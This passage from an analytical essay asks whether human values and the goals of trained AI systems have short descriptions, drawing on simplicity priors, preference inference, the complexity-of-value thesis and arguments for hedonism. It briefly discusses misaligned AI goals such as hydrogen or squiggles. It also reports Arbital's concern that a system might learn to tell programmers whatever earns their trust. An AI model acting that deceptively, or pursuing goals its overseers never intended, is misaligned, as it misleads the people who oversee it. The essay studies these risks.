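Most of the length probably comes from defining pleasure, and some people hope the definition will turn out to be short. In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2017) set out to give a precise and relatively simple theory of *valence*, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Johnson co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI). According to its *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, a mathematical object describes each moment of experience, and the object's symmetry determines how pleasant the moment is.

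Part of the motivation is that pleasure does not seem to be a property of activities. QRI gives the example of listening to a catchy song while working on a hard problem, which may be less fun than doing either alone. A definition of pleasure that added up scores for pleasant activities would therefore be wrong, but adding up the valence of separate moments might avoid this problem.

If the theory is true, a full definition of the goal would need both the instruction "maximize symmetry" and a rule for turning any physical system into the mathematical object that describes its experience. Nobody has that rule. Johnson relies on the aims of integrated information theory, a research programme for finding such a rule, while allowing that its details may be wrong.

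Critics have also asked what "symmetry" means here, since it can be measured in several ways and the brain has no obvious symmetry of the right kind. Swapping its front and back would change it, because each region connects to different things. *A review of principia qualia* argues that without a broader theory of consciousness, we would learn little from experiments linking symmetrical brain states to pleasant feelings.

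A compact theory of pleasure would also create a difficulty for anyone who expects a simplicity bias to lead to hedonium. If pleasure is symmetry in the description of an experience, then symmetry alone is a shorter goal, and a perfect crystal has plenty of it. The same problem could arise for other compact theories on which pleasure is a simple property that unconscious things can also have. A bias strong enough to favour pleasure over a list of goods might favour that property even where nothing is conscious.

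### Whether preferences are simple

A preference theory doesn't have to define pleasure, but it needs a rule for working out what someone wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that favouring simple explanations can't supply that rule.

They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. This complete record is the person's *policy*, π. The observer wants to split it into a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. The planner includes any biases the person has. A pair fits the evidence if

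p(R) = π

Many different pairs fit. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three absurd pairs that fit any policy at all:

1. The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is. On this account, the person wants nothing.
2. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
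3. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account, the person consistently does what they most want to avoid.

The proof that these pairs are simple is short. Start with the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. Each absurd pair therefore exceeds the simplest pair by at most a constant c, which is small in any language where those instructions are short:

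K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

Mindermann and Armstrong also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any pair that fits gives another fitting pair of about the same length. So for any correct account of what a person wants, there is an account that fits equally well in which the person wants the exact opposite. An assistant that acted on the opposite account could do enormous harm. More generally, if an assistant knows nothing about the person's planner, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

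They conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is longer than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to contain a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct pair would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even for the same person at different times, so a pair needs further information to specify which judgements it adopts.

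Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that these are reasons to think the correct pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. The shortest way to write the policy may be to write the person's real planner and real reward and then combine them, much as physicists compress a history of events into laws and initial conditions. If so, the shortest description of any absurd pair would already include the correct pair, because every absurd pair contains the policy. Kokotajlo does not claim that human policies work this way, only that the paper's arguments don't rule it out.

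Defenders of the conjecture answer that the shortest program for a policy need not contain a planner and a reward. They compare the correct pair to a compressed file that holds two pictures, the policy and the facts about bias. That file must be larger than one holding only the policy, unless one picture largely determines the other. Nobody has found a simple way to derive the facts about bias from the policy. This counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, though such a way may still exist.

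How strongly simplicity favours one pair over another depends on the difference in their lengths. If the correct pair is the shortest and its reversed version is ten bits longer, simplicity favours the correct pair by about 1,000 to 1. But if describing human biases adds thousands of bits to the correct pair, simplicity almost rules it out.

Mindermann and Armstrong write about an observer who infers a person's goal, not a system that acquires one. But if they are right, "satisfy people's preferences" takes longer to describe than it seems to, because a definition of preference must include assumptions about what counts as rational. Their zero-reward pair also shows that a system can have a very short goal if all of its complexity is in the planner. Hubinger's sum leaves out this case because it assumes a shared optimizer.

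A list of many goods needs a definition and a weight for each good, and rules for how the goods interact. It is probably the longest of the candidates to describe, though how much longer depends on whether the goods have something in common.

### The same goals in two languages

The ranking also depends on the language. Suppose one language has basic terms only for particles, forces and distances, and builds everything else from them. The other's basic terms are ordinary words, with shorter codes for more common ones. The figures in the table are invented, and they leave out the instruction to produce as much as possible because it is equally long in both languages.

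| Goal | Language of physics | Language of everyday concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 40 bits | 16 bits |
| A high number in the reward register | 5,000 bits | 30 bits |
| Pleasure | 20,000 bits | 12 bits |
| Six goods, with weights | 150,000 bits | 102 bits |

In the language of physics, hydrogen is the shortest goal to describe and pleasure is the third shortest. Under a simplicity prior, this makes hydrogen 2^19,960 times as likely as pleasure, a number with about 6,000 digits. In everyday language, pleasure is the shortest goal. It is four bits shorter than hydrogen, which makes it 16 times as likely under the same prior.

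The theorem that limits how much the choice of language matters doesn't help here, because an interpreter between the two languages would have to define everyday words in terms of particles. By these bit counts, it would be nearly 150,000 bits long, far more than the difference in description length between hydrogen and pleasure.

The list of goods has the longest description in both languages. Switching to everyday concepts cuts its disadvantage against pleasure from 130,000 bits to 90, but 90 bits still makes pleasure about 10^27 times as likely. So even if a system had a ready-made concept for every good on the list, a strict simplicity prior would strongly favour caring about only one of them.

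One possible reply is that simplicity is objective and the various measures all track it imperfectly, a view Carlsmith calls *simplicity realism*. His impression is that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume the view is true. It's hardest to believe in a case like pleasure, which is a single familiar idea to most people but which no one has yet managed to define in terms of physics.

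A different description language would rank the goals differently. If a system's basic terms described its own internal signals, the reward register might be the shortest goal to describe. If they described abstract algorithms instead of physical objects, squiggles would be hard to specify, and the system might aim to fill the universe with computers.

### Hydrogen and squiggles as predictions

Carlsmith's hydrogen example, in which a system trained on gold coins ends up wanting hydrogen, is roughly what the physics ranking predicts if training always finds the shortest goal. Carlsmith does not claim that hydrogen is the simplest goal, even for a system with a world model drawn from physics. He remarks that hydrogen doesn't seem an especially simple idea to humans. The idea of a threat does seem simple to us, plausibly because threats mattered much more to our ancestors. Human goals in general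 have an understandable connection to survival and reproduction, which fits poorly with the idea that minds settle on whatever goal is shortest to describe in physical terms. The comparison is imperfect because the path evolution happened to take may have shaped those goals.

A defender of the simplicity argument could say that training shortens the description of whatever it involves. A system trained on gold coins would then need a short description for gold and a long one for hydrogen. But as Carlsmith points out, training would also shorten the descriptions of reward and of the goal that the designers intended, since it involves both heavily. The stronger this effect, the more the ranking of goals by simplicity depends on what the system encountered in training, and the less anyone can predict it from physics or a dictionary.

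Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky suggested odds of 1 to 3, or a one-in-four chance, but said he had never considered the question before and that the figure could be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. An error of two orders of magnitude in the odds would put the probability anywhere from about 0.3 to 97 per cent, a range too wide to support any ranking of goals.

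He also said he would not be shocked if such a system's goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive when the system reflected on its goals. Or accidental details might enter early in that reflection and stay fixed. His argument depends on the goals being worthless. He would see no more value in nickel squiggles the size of a solar system than in microscopic ones.

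His position makes more sense if training picks a goal at random, with shorter goals more likely, than if it always finds the shortest. Worthless goals can be any length, and there may be enough long ones to make up for the low probability of each. A system could then easily end up with a goal that was long and complicated but still worthless.

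## Whether human values can be compressed

A list of many goods would be much shorter to describe if one principle generated every item on it. Hedonists think they have found such a principle. Yudkowsky thinks there is none, and the complexity-of-value thesis is largely his. Arbital divides it into three claims:

- *Intrinsic complexity.* What people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
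- *Incompressibility.* Attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and no short instruction happens to produce good outcomes by some other route.
- *Fragility.* Leaving out a small part of the specification loses most of the value.

The first two claims are about length and the third is about errors. Length and fragility are separate properties. An encyclopedia, for example, is long but nearly as useful with a page missing. If human values were also long but not fragile, a bias toward simple goals might produce a simplified version of them that was almost as good. To rule this out, the pessimist needs the claim that human values are fragile.

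The thesis also applies only to goals that someone writes out in full beforehand. A system that learned what to want by studying people might need only a short instruction, and Yudkowsky does not deny this.

### One list and many questions

The moral philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

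Perhaps people want some of these only as a means to others. A little more freedom usually makes a person happier, for example, so it is tempting to say that freedom matters because of happiness. Arbital's reply is to ask what a more powerful system would do. If it cared only about happiness and could make only small changes, it might well give people more freedom. If it could do anything, it would find a better method, such as making a huge number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Someone who objects to that future because nobody in it is free must value freedom for its own sake. (A committed hedonist could accept the future and drop the objection.)

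*Monism and Pluralism about Value* distinguishes theories of what people ought to do from theories of what is good. John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant each proposed a single supreme principle of obligation, while W. D. Ross listed several basic duties. But a person could follow just one rule, such as "produce as much good as possible", and still need the whole of Frankena's list to say what counts as good.

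The items on the list need definitions too. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The person explains that beliefs should be true and that friends should be real people. The AI then asks what makes a relationship with a real person a good one.

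The conversation keeps going because each answer contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Three hundred questions with two equally likely answers each would add 300 bits to the goal. Under a simplicity prior, that would make the goal about 10^90 times less likely than a version that left out all the answers.

Arbital calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition. It is weak evidence about how many questions there are, and some of the answers seem to be related. Someone who rejects the simulation because it is not real will probably reject imaginary friends for the same reason, so one principle may settle both questions. Arbital also compares the task to writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, which it says is impossible. Networks now learn to recognise cats from examples, so a learner can acquire a concept that nobody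 could write out, though this doesn't make the concept short.

### How one criterion led to many motives

Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people value so many things. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in an organism's relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why it didn't produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would eat because they knew that starving would prevent them from reproducing. They would have no interest in sex with contraception and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for them. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind is possible in principle.

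Evolution did not build brains that aim directly at genetic fitness, because it works by small changes and can't redesign a brain all at once. No early animal could have understood that eating fat in autumn would help it have offspring the following year, but evolution could make fat taste good. Brains came to find many things rewarding. Each reward followed the behaviour soon enough for an animal to learn from it, and had accompanied successful reproduction over many generations. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. That was a far smaller change than replacing all those rewards with a concept of genetic fitness, which biologists have understood only recently.

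Evolution gave humans what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". People want sugar, sex, status, music and the company of their children, whether or not these things still help them reproduce.

This history is evidence against a simple version of the argument that limited learners end up with simple goals. Evolution searches with limited resources, and its criterion can be stated in a sentence, but it produced creatures with a great many goals. At each step it favoured additions that required little change to the existing animal, and these accumulated into a set of goals that takes a long description. A training process that changes a network a little at a time could do the same.

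The list of human values may still be compressible, because the items on it have a common cause. A biologist who knew how human ancestors lived could have predicted that people would like sugar and love their children, though an enthusiasm for Bach would have been much harder to predict. The more of the list someone can derive from natural selection and the ancestral environment, the shorter its description becomes. Describing the ancestral environment takes many bits, but a system that already knows a lot about prehistory would have most of them.

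### Whether facts are different

According to Arbital, reasoning about facts does have a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Human ancestors had to work out things like where to find fruit and which snakes were poisonous. The abilities they evolved for this were broad enough for their descendants to discover general relativity.

If value had a similar core, a system that learned to act well in a few varied situations would probably also do so in very different ones. Without such a core, good answers to three moral problems may be little evidence that the system will answer a fourth well. Arbital recommends being suspicious of a system that gives correct moral answers it had no way to learn, because it is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it than to have found the core of morality.

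The contrast between values and facts is real, but Arbital probably overstates how simple factual reasoning is, since people also rely on many special-purpose habits of thought. Observations correct beliefs more readily than they correct goals, so factual reasoning might generalize better even if the core of human values had a short description.

### The counting argument

Arbital's main reason to expect incompressibility is that most strings of data have no short description. The proof takes a few lines. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If a string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself, that program is at most n − k bits long. The number of programs of that length or less is:

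1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1

Each program prints at most one string. So the fraction of n-bit strings that have such a program is less than:

2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k)

The result holds in any programming language, because it depends only on the number of short programs.

Arbital applies the counting argument to a 1,000-byte specification of value and says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of that length compress to 990 bytes. This is true, but the actual fraction is far smaller. Saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits, so the fraction is below 2^-79, or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. One in 1,024 is the limit for saving 11 bits. For compression to 10 bytes, the limit is 2^-7919.

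Almost all possible strings look like random noise, but the counting argument applies to a particular string only if there is no reason to expect a pattern in it. Common compression programs shrink English text to less than half its size, because the people who write it follow grammar, repeat words and stick to a subject. Human values came from natural selection, childhood and culture, all of which have plenty of structure, so they are more like English text than like noise. It would be surprising if they did not compress at all.

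However, the optimists' case requires human values to compress a great deal. Even if the 1,000 bytes shrank to 100, a worthless goal of 10 bytes would still be more than 10^216 times as likely under a simplicity prior. A novel also compresses well, but nobody expects a one-line program to print it. Human values have a structured origin, so they are not like random strings, but this is little evidence that they come from one short rule.

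Past attempts to reduce human values to something simple are probably better evidence than the counting argument. Arbital mentions Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce everything people value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce it to progress in compressing what one perceives. In *Rationality Reading Group*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essays, one commenter argues that a really simple model is unlikely to be accurate for something shaped by millions of years of accidents, especially when many clever people have looked for one and failed. Another replies that it is better to test each simple theory and find its mistake than to dismiss it for being simple, because the mistakes help in finding a better theory. The two positions are compatible, since past failures make the next simple theory less likely to be right but don't remove the need to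 examine it.

Human values might also be very short in one sense. Arbital allows that a small Turing machine, with perhaps 100 states, could pick them out by simulating the whole of evolution again and again, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it reached one much like humanity. (If the species came in a fixed order, specifying the right one would take only about 37 bits.) Arbital rules this out because it would need an absurd amount of computing and would create and destroy vast numbers of minds. The thesis therefore concerns descriptions that someone could acceptably use. These are also the descriptions that matter for a bounded learner, which could never run the simulation and so gains nothing from the short program.

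### Values that might not survive reflection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about ethics and decision theory, accepts that people's motives are complicated but questions whether their values are. In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, he considers the values people would hold in *reflective equilibrium*, when their principles and particular judgements agree after full reflection. Much of what people seem to value might turn out to be mere behaviour that they would drop. If so, the evolutionary story explains why human behaviour is complicated but does not show whether human values are.

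One commenter asked whether Dai would give up boredom, since without it he might be content to repeat a single experience forever. Dai thought he might give it up. He disliked the idea of a future without boredom because it seemed too easy, but he could find little reason for that dislike except a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that. In his view, a feeling does not count as a value until the person finds a reason to make it one. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on the person who wants to discard a feeling.

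Another commenter defended complexity as the natural starting assumption, because very few possible sets of values are simple and brains are full of accidental detail. Expecting all that detail to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a grid. Dai answered that some of the detail is plainly irrelevant to values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but nobody would include these facts in a description of what those people value. An argument for complexity therefore has to show that much of the detail is relevant.

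The comparison with air is also doubtful because air molecules move at random, whereas people who reflect on their values often look for principles that unify them. If they succeed, their values will become simpler through this search rather than by chance. It is hard to know in advance how far such a search can go.

Carl Shulman gave a different reason to expect human values to stay complex. Many values make the people who hold them resist losing them. A mother who wants to protect her children would not choose a course of reflection that would end with her not caring about them. The desire for varied experiences might survive in the same way. Shulman added that these values seem hardly more arbitrary than any version of hedonism detailed enough to act on. Another commenter objected that beliefs can also make people resist giving them up, and that this is no reason to keep them. The objection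 is strong if values can be false as beliefs can. If they can't, it is harder to say what mistake the mother would be making by refusing.

Reflection could also change how a person ranks their desires without removing any of them. One commenter enjoys reading funny websites but approves more of writing a novel, and on reflection puts the novel first. Once the novel is going well, though, there is nothing wrong with reading the websites, and a future with room for both would be better than one with only the novel. If reflection usually works like this, it makes the description of a person's values longer by adding a ranking to the list of goods.

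Both sides noticed that the outcome might depend on a person's starting views. Someone who already thinks morality should be simple will discard a lot willingly, while someone who distrusts simplification will guard against it. Dai thought the views of people who reflect on different moral intuitions are more likely to diverge than converge. If so, human values would have no single description length, and a theory could be short enough for one person and far too short for another.

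The commenter cousin_it tried to avoid these questions with a more modest example, asking an AI for a cheeseburger. The AI has to produce one without wrecking the planet or killing the neighbour's dog for meat, so it seems to need a lot of information about what people want. Dai suggested a possible shortcut: penalize the AI for letting anything of consequence except the cheeseburger cross a boundary around it. He also pointed out that failing to think of a simple goal is weak evidence that there isn't one. There are about 10^30 possible 100-bit programs, for example, and nobody has examined more than a tiny fraction of them. "What I really want" could also be simpler than "a cheeseburger, with everything else left as it was", because the second goal has to describe everything that must not change.

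Dai's objection weakens the inference from evolved motives to lasting values, but it doesn't establish that human values are simple, and he did not claim that it did. Judging from the discussion, the best case for complexity is that most people would refuse to give up friendship or sympathy for a neater theory. That case depends on what they would actually decide.

### Leaving something out

How fragile human values are depends largely on how goods combine. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that has 950 of the 1,000 bytes that specify worthwhile happiness. It could achieve none of the possible value, rather than 95 per cent of it, because the missing 50 bytes might contain the requirement that someone be conscious. The AI would then arrange perfect lives with nobody to experience them. Yudkowsky's other examples include a future without boredom, in which people repeat one ideal experience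 forever, and a future without contact with reality, in which they live inside pleasant illusions.

Suppose there are ten goods and a future scores 1 on each except consciousness, where it scores 0. That future is worth 9 out of 10 if we add the scores, but nothing if we multiply them. Consciousness seems to work like a multiplier, since it is hard to see what friendship or beauty would be worth without it. Adventure does not, because a safe and happy life without it still has a lot of value.

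Katja Grace, an AI researcher, points out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific changes, and many others would matter less. If someone's ideal balance gave friendship a weight of 0.137, rounding it to 0.14 would make almost no difference. So probably only some parts of human value are fragile, and the effect of a simplicity bias depends on which parts it removes. The bias would most strongly favour dropping whatever takes many bits to define and makes little difference in training. Consciousness is a worrying candidate, because nobody has a short definition of it and a system could do well at most tasks without one.

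Dai has argued that complex values could lead to a very simple future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he imagines an alien who has all the values of a normal human being but also wants, far more than anything else, to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is much the same thing as hedonium. As long as the alien can't do this, it behaves like everyone around it. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will end up full of orgasmium, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

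People may resemble the alien more than they realise. Most human desires, such as the desire for good friends or a secure home, can be satisfied with far less than a galaxy's resources. If only a few values can always be satisfied further with more resources, those values will determine how nearly all of the universe is used. Suppose that nine goods reach a maximum of 100 points each, while happiness adds one point for every happy life without limit. With ten billion happy lives, the nine goods together supply 900 points out of about ten billion. An AI that pursued happiness alone would lose less than a ten-millionth of the total.

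If this is right, a goal containing only the few values that scale could provide almost everything people want. But the calculation adds the goods together, and Dai says it would fail for goods that multiply. If a happy life counts for much only when the person is free and has real friends, the goal must also include freedom and friendship, which makes it long again. Dai's shortcut therefore depends on goods mostly adding, and Yudkowsky's argument for fragility works if they mostly multiply instead. Dai was also unsure which human values scale. Even on his assumptions, a simplicity bias would have to select a value that people actually hold as well as one that scales, and hydrogen scales but isn't something people value.

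Simple values do not always lead to simple futures either, as Dai also notes. One reader of his essay gave the example of living things, which tend to leave as many offspring as they can and have become immensely varied in the process. Another replied that an outcome can look complicated and still have a short description. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and one of them is best, a program can find it by checking them all, so:

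K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of possible outcomes) + K(utility function) + constant

By this measure, a simple goal in a simply described world has a simple best outcome, even if that outcome looks intricate. But no real system could check every possibility, and one that tried to fill the universe with pleasure might build spacecraft and power stations and fight wars with other civilizations. Another commenter observed that people care about a different kind of complexity, that of conscious minds and their societies. A universe full of elaborate machinery might contain neither.

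### Predicting people's choices

Researchers have also studied compression by looking for short rules that predict what people choose. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) worked with data from the Moral Machine, a website that collected roughly forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They used a neural network's predictions to find what was missing from a simpler, more readable model of the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis and colleagues, describes a method that extracts a few written principles from people's preferences between pairs of AI responses. A language model then uses these principles to reconstruct the preferences.

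The success of such a model depends on how many bits it saves. Recording 1,000 choices between two options takes 1,000 bits if each option is equally likely. Suppose a short rule predicts 90 per cent of them. Someone who has the rule only needs to record where it goes wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per choice, or 469 bits in all. A rule that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves 722 bits, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves 81. Each total must also include the length of the rule.

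A rule can therefore seem very successful while more than 40 per cent of the information in the data remains unexplained. Some of that remainder is noise, since people press the wrong button or answer differently on different days, and some comes from disagreements between people. But some may come from values that the rule leaves out, and we cannot tell how much from accuracy alone. The length of the written principles also does not include the information needed to specify the concepts they use, such as honesty, which the language model already has.

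Everyday choices are a particularly poor guide to extreme outcomes. The rules "save as many lives as possible" and "make the number of living people as large as possible" lead to the same choice in most car crashes, but they conflict over whether to cover every habitable planet with people whose lives are barely worth living. Even millions of crashes in which the two rules agree would provide no evidence about which one people accept.

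Arbital makes a similar point about labelled examples in general, which may not contain the distinctions needed to settle all 1,000 bytes of a specification. If 50 bytes remain open, they can be filled in 2^400 ways, or about 10^120, all of which fit the data equally well. Most might be harmless variations, but some could leave out something like consciousness.

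## The case that the right goal is simple

People could value many different things and be mistaken about most of them. What is really good might then have a short description, even though a full description of human values would be long. Hedonists, who count only pleasure as good in itself, think something like this is true. *Hedonistic utilitarians* add that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it.

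This contradicts many ordinary moral judgements, so its defenders need some reason to trust it more than those judgements.

### Sidgwick's few principles

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, gave one of the most careful cases for the view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He began with rules that most people accept and tried to make them precise. People should keep their promises, for example, but it is unclear whether this covers a promise to someone who has since died, or one that the other person obtained by lying. Sidgwick thought that common sense left such questions open, and that people usually settled them by asking which answer would make life go better. The rules therefore looked to him like rough methods for producing happiness.

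He did think a few very general principles were sound. One is that a person's good next year matters as much as the same amount of good today. Another is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Since these principles don't specify what is good, he also asked whether knowledge or beauty would be worth anything if they made no difference to conscious life. He decided they would not, and that the ultimate good was desirable consciousness, by which he meant happiness.

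The last step is open to question, because friendship may require conscious friends and still be valuable for more than how it feels. Sidgwick also admitted that he could not refute an egoist, who cares only about his own happiness and finds egoism just as evident.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to break this tie in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Natural selection would have favoured people who looked after themselves and their relatives, so it can explain why selfishness and family loyalty seem reasonable, whether or not they are. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is harder to explain this way, since acting on it would have left our ancestors with fewer offspring. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that this belief more probably comes from reason. They also defend hedonism, though less confidently.

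A critic can answer that people may have reached impartiality by extending an evolved sympathy for their relatives, without discovering any moral truth. And natural selection explains very well why we think pain is bad. Anyone who uses evolution to cast doubt on other moral beliefs needs a reason to exempt this one.

### What introspection might reveal

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), offers such a reason. He starts with an argument that seems to leave us with no moral beliefs at all:

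1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree about morality a great deal, so moral error is common.
3. Where error is common, we should keep only the beliefs that we formed in a reliable way.
4. If moral error is common, we have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs.
5. We should therefore give up all our moral beliefs.

One of Sinhababu's examples of disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, his son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Nobody in the poem seeks vengeance for the women, and their deaths are a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu also answers the objection that people in different cultures share basic values and disagree mostly about facts. He argues that beliefs about facts often follow moral ones. For instance, people who already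 think that men should have authority over women will readily believe that women are less rational.

He defends the third step by saying you can infer that many of your moral beliefs are false because many of other people's are, just as you can infer that you have an appendix because investigators have found one in other people. As for the fourth step, any method that produced most of our moral beliefs must also have produced much of the error, which counts against ordinary intuition. Looking for principles that fit our judgements does not help if the judgements are untrustworthy.

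Sinhababu thinks the fourth step has one exception, *phenomenal introspection*, which means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like. He argues that when you feel pleasure, you can tell that the experience is good, just as you can tell that your experience of yellow is bright when you look at a lemon. Introspection can be mistaken, but even sceptics about it accept that people can tell when they are in serious pain. Evolution gives us less reason to doubt introspection, because creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died. On this account, natural selection made introspection reliable, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product.

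If your experience is good in itself, someone else's identical experience must be good too, so the argument does not lead to egoism. Sinhababu then uses what he takes to be truths about moral concepts, such as that a state of affairs is better to the extent that it contains more goodness. To reach hedonistic utilitarianism, he still needs principles for adding up pleasure and for judging acts by their results.

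His conclusion is also more cautious than ordinary hedonism. He doubts that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves but does not deny it.

The argument depends heavily on whether introspection finds *moral* value. Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, but the claim that it makes the world better goes further, and some people who attend to their pleasures may notice only the feeling. If they disagree with Sinhababu about what introspection reveals, his worry about disagreement applies to the one method he wanted to keep. The gap between feeling and value is especially wide for anyone who thinks that goodness is something beyond natural facts. On that view, a person could know everything about how pleasure feels and still have no access to its value.

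Sinhababu tries to close the gap by identifying goodness with pleasure, much as chemists identified water with H2O. He also suggests that moral feelings represent things by resembling them. In his view, horror is a fitting response to a war because horror is unpleasant and so is the suffering it will cause. Hope and delight are pleasant, so they fit pleasure. He does not defend this theory there, and someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the last step.

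Sinhababu gives a related argument in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He starts from the premise that something is good if and only if it should please every possible being capable of moral perception. He says that something should please a being if it makes that being's pleasure accurate, and that only pleasure does this for all such beings. A pluralist will probably dispute the last premise, since delight in a friend's honesty seems accurate too.

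### Drawing a curve through moral judgements

Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, defends simple theories in a different way, by treating moral judgements as measurements that contain errors. He credits the economist Robin Hanson with the idea. Scientists who want to predict one quantity from another often draw a curve through their data points. They can always find a complicated curve that goes through every point, but it usually predicts new points badly because it also fits the errors, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*. A straight line that misses most of the original points may predict new ones better.

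Suppose that each patient cured of some illness adds 10 points of value. Someone who doesn't know this judges the value of curing one, two, three and four patients, and her judgements are slightly off. The table compares the straight line that best fits her judgements with a cubic curve, which has enough adjustable numbers to match all four.

| Patients cured | True value | Her judgement | Straight line | Cubic curve |
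|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 20.3 | 17 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 29.7 | 33 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 39.1 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | – | 48.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | – | 57.9 | −73 |

The line misses every judgement, by up to 3.3 points, but it is close to the truth everywhere. The cubic curve fits the four cases she considered exactly, but elsewhere it implies that curing nobody is better than curing four people, and that curing six is a disaster. A moral theory with a special clause for every troublesome case could go wrong in a similar way.

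The example favours simplicity because the true relationship in it is a straight line. If each extra cure were worth slightly less than the one before, a straight line would be wrong, and the error would grow with the number of cures. Beckstead accepts that always choosing the simplest curve and ignoring the data is also a mistake. How far to trust a simple theory depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how much error the judgements contain.

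A calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a simple theory starts out 100 times as plausible as a complicated one, and that the two disagree about ten cases. Our judgements side with the complicated theory in all ten. If a judgement is right with probability p, each case multiplies the odds in favour of the complicated theory by:

p / (1 − p)

If our judgements are right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, each case multiplies the odds in favour of the complicated theory by 9. Ten cases multiply them by about 3.5 billion, which leaves that theory ahead by 35 million to 1. If our judgements are right only 60 per cent of the time, each case multiplies the odds by 1.5 and ten cases multiply them by about 58, so the simple theory stays slightly ahead even though it contradicts all ten judgements.

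However, the errors may not be independent. Beckstead compares two compasses. The first wobbles, but is as likely to point too far left as too far right, so its owner can find north by averaging many readings. The second is set to wobble around a single reading of the first, so averaging its readings can't reveal how far off that original reading was. If our ten judgements are like readings from the second compass, all right or all wrong together, they count as only one judgement. Even if that judgement is 90 per cent reliable, the simple theory is still favoured by about 11 to 1.

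Beckstead gives several reasons to think that moral judgements are like this. Slavery and the mistreatment of women once seemed acceptable to many people, including some great philosophers. Psychologists have found that people will pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. In another experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, apparently because they were thinking about proportions. Philosophers have also shown that some deeply held convictions contradict one another.

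None of this shows that the moral truth is simple. Beckstead claims that people who already use simplicity as a standard should give it more weight once they see how unreliable their judgements are, which might move some of them toward theories such as utilitarianism. He does not argue that simplicity is the right standard. He also thinks that judgements about general principles, like judgements about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. That is a problem for Sidgwick, whose principles have to seem true when we think about them.

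Some counterexamples are still strong evidence against a theory. Suppose ten people live in torment, each with a wellbeing of −100. Adding 90 people at −99 raises the average to −99.1, so a theory that aims for the highest average implies that adding them makes things better. Derek Parfit used a case like this against average utilitarianism. Beckstead finds it powerful because it is unlike the cases that made the theory attractive, and because people are very confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

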